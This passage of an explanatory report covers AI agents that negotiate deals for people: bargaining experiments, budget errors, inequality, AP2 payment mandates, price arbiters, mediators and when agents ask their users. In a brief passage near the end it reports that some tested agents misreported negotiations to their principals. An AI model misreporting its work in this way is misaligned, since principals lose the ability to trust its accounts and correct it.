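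Instructions may still matter despite this result. The participants chose their own style, and those who chose aggression may have differed in other ways. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, where everyone used the same model, the instructions made a large difference. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), an experiment in which people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, also found that outcomes depended on who wrote them. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with this. Asking an agent to be tough is only one kind of instruction, and it may not be a very useful one.

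Some losses in Project Deal had nothing to do with bargaining. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A stronger negotiator might have paid less, but the principal still wouldn't have needed a second snowboard.

Anthropic calls the project a pilot with self-selected participants, and it compared only two of its own models. But the random assignment makes the effects on deals and prices more credible than most evidence on this question.

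### Overspending and other expensive mistakes

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested more models in a simulated market. They collected 100 real products, including cars, electronics and houses, and used 50 of them. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its own budget, while the seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost. They set five buyer budgets for each product, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no acceptable deal existed, so both agents should have walked away.

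Nine models played both buyer and seller against each other and against themselves: o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss from using a weaker agent by taking negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline, then replacing one side with GPT-3.5 or a Qwen2.5 model. Buyers with the weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with it received 7% to 14% less.

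Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lower earnings, but their figures are the prices paid. The loss is larger as a share of profit, because the seller still has to cover the cost of the product. A Toyota Camry in their data retails at $26,995 and costs the dealer an estimated $21,596. At the average discounts in the experiment, a dealer using DeepSeek-R1 would make about $3,750 on it, and one using GPT-3.5 about $715. The buyers' loss is also larger when measured by discount instead of price, since the two weakest buyers got about 3% off the retail price and DeepSeek-R1 got 6%. These comparisons rest on only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and the average payment was $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties dominate the percentages.

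The agents also made mistakes that no principal would accept:

- *Overspending.* Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of negotiations and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other models did so in less than 5%.
- *Selling at a loss.* Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in 7.9% of negotiations, and most models did so more often when the buyer's budget was very low.
- *Paying more than the list price.* Some buyers' agents with large budgets told the seller what they could spend, and then accepted a price near that figure.
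- *Endless haggling.* Some agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the negotiation hit its limit of 30 rounds.

Buyers' agents also bargained less hard when they had larger budgets. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of this difference arises because an agent whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But agents with generous budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. A tenant who tells her agent that she could pay $1,100 if necessary may therefore pay more than one who says $1,000.

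### Do the gaps persist in newer models?

Newer models have since replaced all nine of these, as well as Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. GPT-3.5, which accounts for the largest losses, was already old in 2025. The closest thing to a replication with later models is the experiment by Liang and Xu, in which a buyer and a seller negotiate a supply contract. They also paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, 240 times with each model as the buyer. The table gives the buyer's share of the gains.

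| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model got more whether it was buying or selling, but the benefit of a better agent depends on the agent it faces. A buyer who upgrades from GPT-5-mini gains more than ten percentage points against a GPT-5-mini seller, but less than three against a GPT-5.2 seller.

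When models come from different companies, the stronger one doesn't always win. Liang and Xu had the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate with each other. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7% of the gains as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller. A principal who pays for one company's best model may still do badly against another company's.

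Expensive mistakes seem to be disappearing faster than the gaps in bargaining. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, two older models that Zhu and colleagues had also tested, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of the loss-making contracts that were accepted. GPT-4o-mini accepted a loss in 36.2% of its negotiations, although it had almost never exceeded a plain budget in the earlier test. An agent can check a budget by comparing it with the price, but it has to calculate the profit on a supply contract from uncertain demand. The seven models that reason at length before answering accepted a loss in at most 2.9% of negotiations.

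### Whether such agents will widen inequality

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of inequality: whether people have an agent at all, how good their agents are, and how many they have. For example, a landlord with many agents could bargain with fifty applicants at once, while each applicant has a single agent bargaining for one flat.

Agents may widen inequality because better models usually cost more, so people with money can buy better agents. When agents bargain against each other, part of what one principal gains comes from the other. A landlord with a better agent, for example, can get a tenant to agree to a higher rent. People with few other resources are also likely to depend more on their agents, as Sharp and colleagues point out, so a bad agent harms them more. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents may work less well in some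 languages than in others.

Differences in people's skill at instructing agents may also make outcomes unequal. *Agentic Interactions* compared people who bargained themselves with people who bargained through agents, and outcomes were at least as unequal with agents. Everyone's agent used the same model, so differences between models can't explain the inequality. But according to the abstract, traits such as gender and personality sometimes had the opposite effect when people bargained through agents. Some people who bargain badly in person may therefore do well through an agent, even if outcomes are just as unequal overall.

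The reply is that most people have never had anyone to bargain for them. A large landlord already has lawyers and letting agents, while a tenant has to search online in their spare time. Even a mediocre AI agent can compare offers, fill in forms and keep asking for a refund when a company stalls. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) concedes that unequal agents are a problem but calls it an open question whether they are worse than existing inequalities. It argues that agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms have over their users.

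One experiment suggests that agents can help even people who don't use them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three and could use an AI adviser, an AI coach or an agent that acted for them. Most people preferred the adviser, but participants earned the most when they had access to the agent. About half of the extra gains went to people who didn't use it, because they received better offers from those who did. However, the improvement over groups without AI was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Because everyone had access to the same agent, the experiment also can't show what happens when one side's agent is much better.

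Both arguments can be right, because they make different comparisons. Suppose a poor tenant who bargains alone gets 30% of the gains from a lease, and a rich tenant with a professional negotiator gets 50%. With a free agent the poor tenant gets 40%, and with an expensive one the rich tenant gets 70%. The poor tenant is better off, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 30. Whether this is progress depends on whether the poor tenant's share matters more than the gap. Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called universal basic agency, which would allow this outcome because it would guarantee everyone an agent of sufficient quality but let others buy better ones. But if landlords respond with stronger agents and the poor tenant's share falls to 25%, she is worse off by either standard.

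Existing experiments don't show which of these cases is more likely. Project Deal compared strong agents with weak ones, but it had no market in which people bargained for themselves. *Agentic Interactions* had one, but it held the model fixed. A trial could help decide the matter by randomly assigning tenants to bargain alone, with a free agent, or with the best agent available, and assigning landlords in the same way. If tenants with little money or bargaining experience got better terms with the free agent than alone, even against landlords with the best agent, that would support the reply. If they got worse terms than alone, the pessimists would be right in the most important sense. The difference in terms between tenants with the free agent and those with the best one would show how much advantage money buys, and repeating the trial with each generation of models would show whether that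 advantage is shrinking.

Sharp and colleagues also suggest tracking how many people use agents at each income level, and how much worse free agents do than paid ones on the same tasks. All of these studies would have to record the terms people got, not just whether they were satisfied, because in Project Deal people with weaker agents found their deals just as fair as people with stronger agents did.

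## Mandates, arbiters and mediators

If principals rarely notice a bad deal, their complaints won't correct their agents, so some protection has to be in place before the agents start talking. A principal can limit what its agent may sign, let a fixed rule set the price, agree with the other principal on which agents to send or how to instruct them, or have its agent check back with it.

### Signed mandates

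The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of rules for purchases by AI agents that works as an extension of A2A. Google announced it on 16 September 2025 with more than 60 partner companies, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. Suppose someone asks her agent for a pair of red shoes. In the first version of the protocol, the purchase runs like this if she is there to approve it:

1. The agent writes down what it understands her to want in an *intent mandate*, and she confirms it.
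2. The agent sends the intent mandate to the shop's agent, which draws up a *cart mandate* with the exact shoes, price and delivery address. The shop itself signs this, which commits it to supplying the shoes on those terms.
3. Her agent shows her the cart and asks how she wants to pay.
4. Her agent prepares a *payment mandate*, which tells the bank and the card network that an AI agent took part and that she was present.
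5. She checks the cart and the payment on a trusted screen, and her device adds a cryptographic signature.
6. The shop's payment processor uses the payment mandate to get the payment details from her digital wallet, takes the money and sends out receipts.

If the user will be away at the time of purchase, for example when she wants concert tickets bought the moment they go on sale, she signs the intent mandate itself, with a budget and an expiry time, and the agent buys without her. The newer version of AP2, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only checkout mandates and payment mandates. Each is either "open", which sets limits in advance, or "closed", which covers one particular purchase.

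A mandate lets the other side check whether an agent's "agreed" binds anyone, which the landlord's agent could not do in the tenancy example. It also stops an agent from exceeding its authority, because ordinary code compares the purchase with what the user signed. Version 0.2 treats every AI agent in the chain as a potential attacker. An agent can't use an open mandate at a second shop until the first shop has rejected it, so the agent can't buy two pairs of shoes by mistake.

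But a user can sign a valid mandate for the wrong item. In one of AP2's examples, the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the cart without noticing. The signed cart then shows that she accepted the blue ones, which will probably count against her in a dispute. If the agent had bought blue shoes in her absence, the signed intent mandate would support her instead. A mandate protects only the wishes that somebody has written down correctly, and version 0.2 of AP2 treats how the agent works out what the user wants as "outside of the scope". Even with a valid mandate, an agent in Project Swap would still have ranked 39% of pairs of books in the wrong order. Some mistakes are also harder to spot than the wrong shoes. The tenant, for example, can't tell from a twelve-month lease that her agent could have got a shorter one.

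A mandate can also reveal the buyer's budget to the shop. In the protocol's first version, the shop receives the intent mandate, so it learns that the buyer wants two concert tickets near the stage and would pay up to $1,000. If several kinds of seat fit, the protocol lets the shop either ask her which she wants or sell her the cheapest. A shop that knows her budget has a reason to recommend seats that use all of it. Under version 0.2, agents are supposed to show each party only the limits it needs to check. That could hide the budget from the shop if the payment firms check the amount, but some shops process their own payments and might still see it.

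AP2's first version lists real-time negotiation between buyers' and sellers' agents as a long-term goal. For now, agents can use the protocol to complete a deal securely, but they have to agree on the terms some other way.

### A rule that sets the price

One approach is to have a program set the price. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a system by Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT company Cognizant. Each side confidentially gives its limit to an *arbiter*, which is ordinary code that returns either a price or a refusal. Language models may look for offers and talk to the other side, but they don't choose the binding figures.

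In the published example, a travel package has a list price of $1,050. The buyer's ceiling is $1,000 and the seller's floor is $910. The arbiter takes the lower of the ceiling and the list price, here $1,000, and picks the price *p* that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

(1,000 − *p*) × (*p* − 910)

This is Nash's rule from the warehouse example. The product of the two sides' gains is largest at the midpoint, $955, where each side gains $45. If the ceiling were $900, the arbiter would report that no agreement is possible. The buyer still has to approve the offer before any money moves.

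The arbiter removes several of the failures described earlier. An agent can't reveal a limit it doesn't control, exceed the budget or give way because the other side is persistent. Bargaining skill no longer affects the price either. The tenant who would pay up to $1,100 had a weak agent, which agreed to $1,060 with a landlord who would accept $900. With the arbiter, the tenant would have paid $1,000.

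However, the rule rewards misstatement. If the seller gives a floor of $950 instead of $910, the price rises to $975 and the seller gains another $20. The buyer can likewise gain by understating its ceiling. But if the seller says $950 and the buyer says $940, the arbiter finds no agreement, and they lose a deal worth $90 to them together. Cognizant acknowledges that the system has no safeguard against this.

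Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out in 1983 how far each side should exaggerate when the price is the midpoint. Suppose both know only that each limit is equally likely to be anything from $800 to $1,100. In the equilibrium they found, a seller with floor *S* and a buyer with ceiling *B* state

875 + ⅔(*S* − 800) and 825 + ⅔(*B* − 800)

The seller with a floor of $910 then states about $948, and the buyer with a ceiling of $1,000 states about $958. They settle at $953, close to the honest price, because the two exaggerations nearly cancel. But a buyer with a ceiling of $970 would state $938, which is below the seller's figure, so there would be no sale even though there was $60 to share. In this equilibrium, a sale goes through only if the true limits are at least $75 apart.

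The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no rule can capture more of the possible gains in this case without outside money. The midpoint rule also has other equilibria, some of them worse. The arbiter protects principals from their agents' bargaining mistakes, but it can't make the principals honest with each other.

It doesn't fully protect their secrets either. A buyer who stated $1,000 and pays $955 can calculate that the seller stated 2 × 955 − 1,000 = $910, and can use that figure the next time. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) presents a later version in which a personal agent books a hotel room. This version restricts repeated negotiations over the same booking so that an agent can't keep changing its offer to find the lowest price the hotel will accept, but one completed deal is still enough to calculate what the hotel stated.

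The arbiter also considers only price. If a tenant cares mostly about the date and a landlord mostly about the length of the lease, splitting every difference gives each 5 points, while a trade would give each 8. An arbiter that applied Nash's rule to whole leases would choose the trade, since 8 × 8 is more than 5 × 5. But each side would then have to report how much every term is worth to it, which creates more chances to misreport, deliberately or by mistake.

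### Mediating the choice of agents

A mediator could also step in before the agents meet. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, by Madmon and Tennenholtz, treats the choice of agents as a game between principals. Each principal's move is to pick an agent, including its model, prompt and tools, whereas in a delegation game the agents are given. A principal's payoff is what it can expect once all the chosen agents have interacted, minus the cost of its own agent.

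In their example, two firms negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second firm can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the deal slightly more valuable overall but shifts bargaining power towards that firm. The first firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | First: strong | First: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Second: strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
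| **Second: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Second: strong with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Second: cheap with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first firm does best with the cheap model, and the second with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other firm does. Each ends up with 3.90. Both would do better if each used the strong model and neither used the tool, although the first firm would gain only 0.01.

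A platform that hosts the negotiation could ban the tool. Both firms would still choose cheap models, and the total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. But the second firm would get 3.85 instead of 3.90, so it would have a reason to avoid that platform. To reach the outcome that is better for both, the mediator would have to keep both firms from switching to cheap models. Madmon and Tennenholtz mostly judge mediators by total welfare, but they suggest that a mediator could also be required to ensure that nobody loses.

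A mediator can sometimes get the firms to coordinate just by promising a payment. Suppose the firms must choose whether their agents write in free prose or in a structured format. If both choose prose, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any firm that chooses prose while the other doesn't. Prose is then the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. To treat both firms equally, the mediator can instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both. Each firm then gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it.

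Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested mediation on results from earlier bargaining experiments with 13 language models. Without a mediator, the principals would choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both principals to Google's Gemini models increased total welfare by 11%, but only if the mediator also excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, both might have chosen it and done worse than with no mediator. Recommending particular pairs of models, backed by small vouchers, increased welfare by 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

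All of these models are old, and the mediator had a table of how every pair performs, which someone would have to measure again after each release. A platform may also recommend the models that earn it the most, which would make it another shadow principal. This kind of mediation also doesn't help an agent understand its principal, because in the formal model each principal's payoff from each pair of agents is already known.

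*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator that acts after each agent has chosen a move, and only for agents that choose to delegate that move to it. The mediator calculates what the agents would have received from their original moves, then looks for the outcome with the highest welfare that leaves no delegating agent worse off. To do this, it has to know the agents' payoffs, which a tenant's agent has good reason to keep private.

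### Instructions that leave nobody worse off

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a joint change to the principals' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off, no matter how their representatives would have behaved without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). In their opening example, two countries want to annex the same oil-rich desert, and both fear the war that would follow if neither gave way. They send representatives whose judgement they trust. The countries may jointly instruct these representatives to ignore some strategies and to value outcomes differently from the countries themselves.

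Reducing the harm from a clash can leave both principals worse off. Suppose the two principals who divide 100 can each give their agent a minimum of 0 or 60. If both get nothing when the negotiation fails, each chooses 60 with a probability of 60% and receives 32 on average. If a mediator instead pays each of them 10 when it fails, choosing 60 becomes less risky. Each then does so with a probability of 75%, and the average each receives falls to 27.5, even including the compensation.

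A safe Pareto improvement avoids this by changing all the outcomes in proportion. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the method with a version of the game of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and the second player can also concede but never does, because swerving always earns it more.

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
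|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This keeps the payoffs in the same order and halves every difference between them, so the representatives should play the new game just as they would have played the old one. No outcome is worse for either side than in the old game.

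The principals create the new payoffs by making binding promises about what will happen after their representatives choose. If the first representative chooses to dare and the second to swerve, the second player concedes, which gives payoffs of 8 and 0, and the first player then pays the second 3. If both representatives choose to dare, a lottery decides between a real crash, with probability 5/12, and both players swerving. The crash has to remain possible because the representatives would have no reason to swerve if clashing were harmless.

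Both principals can accept the new game without agreeing on what would have happened otherwise. This holds even if each is sure that its own representative would have won, in which case no fixed settlement will satisfy both.

This relies on the representatives playing two games with the same structure in the same way. The assumption is reasonable for ideal players but doubtful for language models, since harmless-looking changes in wording affected how far pricing agents raised their prices. The principals also need to know the payoffs and be able to bind themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, make it easier for principals to bind themselves by using promises that others can check from how the game went, such as a promise not to take certain actions.

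Some conflicts allow no such improvement. When the two principals who divide 100 agree, they already share the full 100, so neither can gain without the other losing. The payoffs from agreement therefore have to stay the same, and so does the zero for failed talks if the game is to keep its proportions. In this example, the method can't undo the damage from strategic delegation unless a third party takes part. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling an outsider a financial contract whose value depends on what the representatives choose. They find that this makes an improvement possible in almost any game in which the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

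*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) covers agents that are programs and defines the improvement more broadly. Two programs can both contain a renegotiation clause, which replaces a wasteful outcome with one that is better for both. For any given pair of programs, the clause can only help. But a principal who counts on it may send a tougher program, much as the payment of 10 encouraged both principals to choose 60.

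### Going back to the principal

The simplest remedy is for the agent to stop and ask when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the burden of the interruption. Suppose the tenant gets 8 points if her agent trades away the right term and 2 if it trades away the wrong one. If the agent is 61% sure which term matters more to her, asking would gain her 0.39 × 6 = 2.34 points on average. If it is 90% sure, asking would gain her only 0.6. If having to answer is as bad for her as losing 1 point, the agent should ask in the first case and go ahead in the second.

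This requires the agent to know how likely it is to be wrong. When Li and colleagues asked agents about the other side's priorities, the agents were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. They may be no better at judging their own principals. A fixed rule is more dependable. In Liu's test, for example, the agent could accept a good offer alone but had to ask about a middling one.

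Such a rule can reveal information to the other side, though. If the tenant's agent pauses only at middling offers, the landlord's agent can tell from the pause that the last offer was acceptable but not good. To prevent this, the tenant's agent would have to pause equally long before every answer, or consult her only at times fixed in advance.

Questions also take up the principal's time, and somebody else may take the flat while the agent waits for her reply. If the agent asks too often, she may start approving things without reading them, like the buyer who signed for the blue shoes. Long and colleagues built a system that asks fewer questions by saving each answer as a rule for later cases.

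Asking doesn't help much if the principal has nothing to add. The agents that Pan and colleagues tested got better deals when they could consult a user, but not when the user left every decision to them. The agent also has to describe the negotiation accurately when it asks, and agents in both that experiment and Liu's test sometimes misreported it to their principals.

AP2 partly addresses this. Version 0.2 requires the screen where the user approves a purchase to run on ordinary code, without a language model. A user who is present therefore sees the checkout the shop signed and doesn't have to rely on her agent's description. A letting platform could likewise show the tenant the landlord's signed offer next to her agent's summary, but she still wouldn't know whether her agent was right that the landlord wouldn't accept a lower rent.

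In the tests by Pan and colleagues and by Liu, a program played the principal. The tests therefore show how consulting the principal affects the deal, but not how many questions a human principal, such as a tenant, would tolerate during a working day.

Who decides whether to ask the principal also matters. In AP2's first version, the shop can require an absent buyer to come back and choose between several seats. The shop will weigh the sales it loses by asking against the returns it avoids, and neither has much to do with whether the buyer would want to be disturbed.

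### Anthropic's negotiating norms

Anthropic has reportedly held talks with law firms about how its agents should negotiate and when they should ask. The accounts of these talks are based on the Financial Times article *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*, published on 18 October 2026. They rely on two unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to NDTV Profit, the company is examining "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The Insider, a Russian news site, adds that the company is studying how insistent such agents should be.

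In Clubic's account, one source said that Anthropic wants to know when an agent should go back to its user during a negotiation, and the other described the signed instructions that the company has considered. Clubic compares these instructions to the mandate in the French Civil Code, which since 1804 has let one person authorize another to act in their name, within set limits. None of these accounts describes a rule that Anthropic has adopted.

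Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must let the client decide whether to accept a settlement. A similar rule for AI agents would require the tenant to approve the final lease but let her agent handle the earlier offers.

In a paper on the book swap published under their own names, Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass a licensing exam (reported in Swedish in Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*). They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A short exercise might show this, which a signature can't. Before the talks begin, the tenant could rank a few possible leases and have her agent rank the same ones without seeing her answers. If they disagreed about which of two leases was better as often as the agents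 and participants in Project Swap did about books, she would know to make the important decisions herself.
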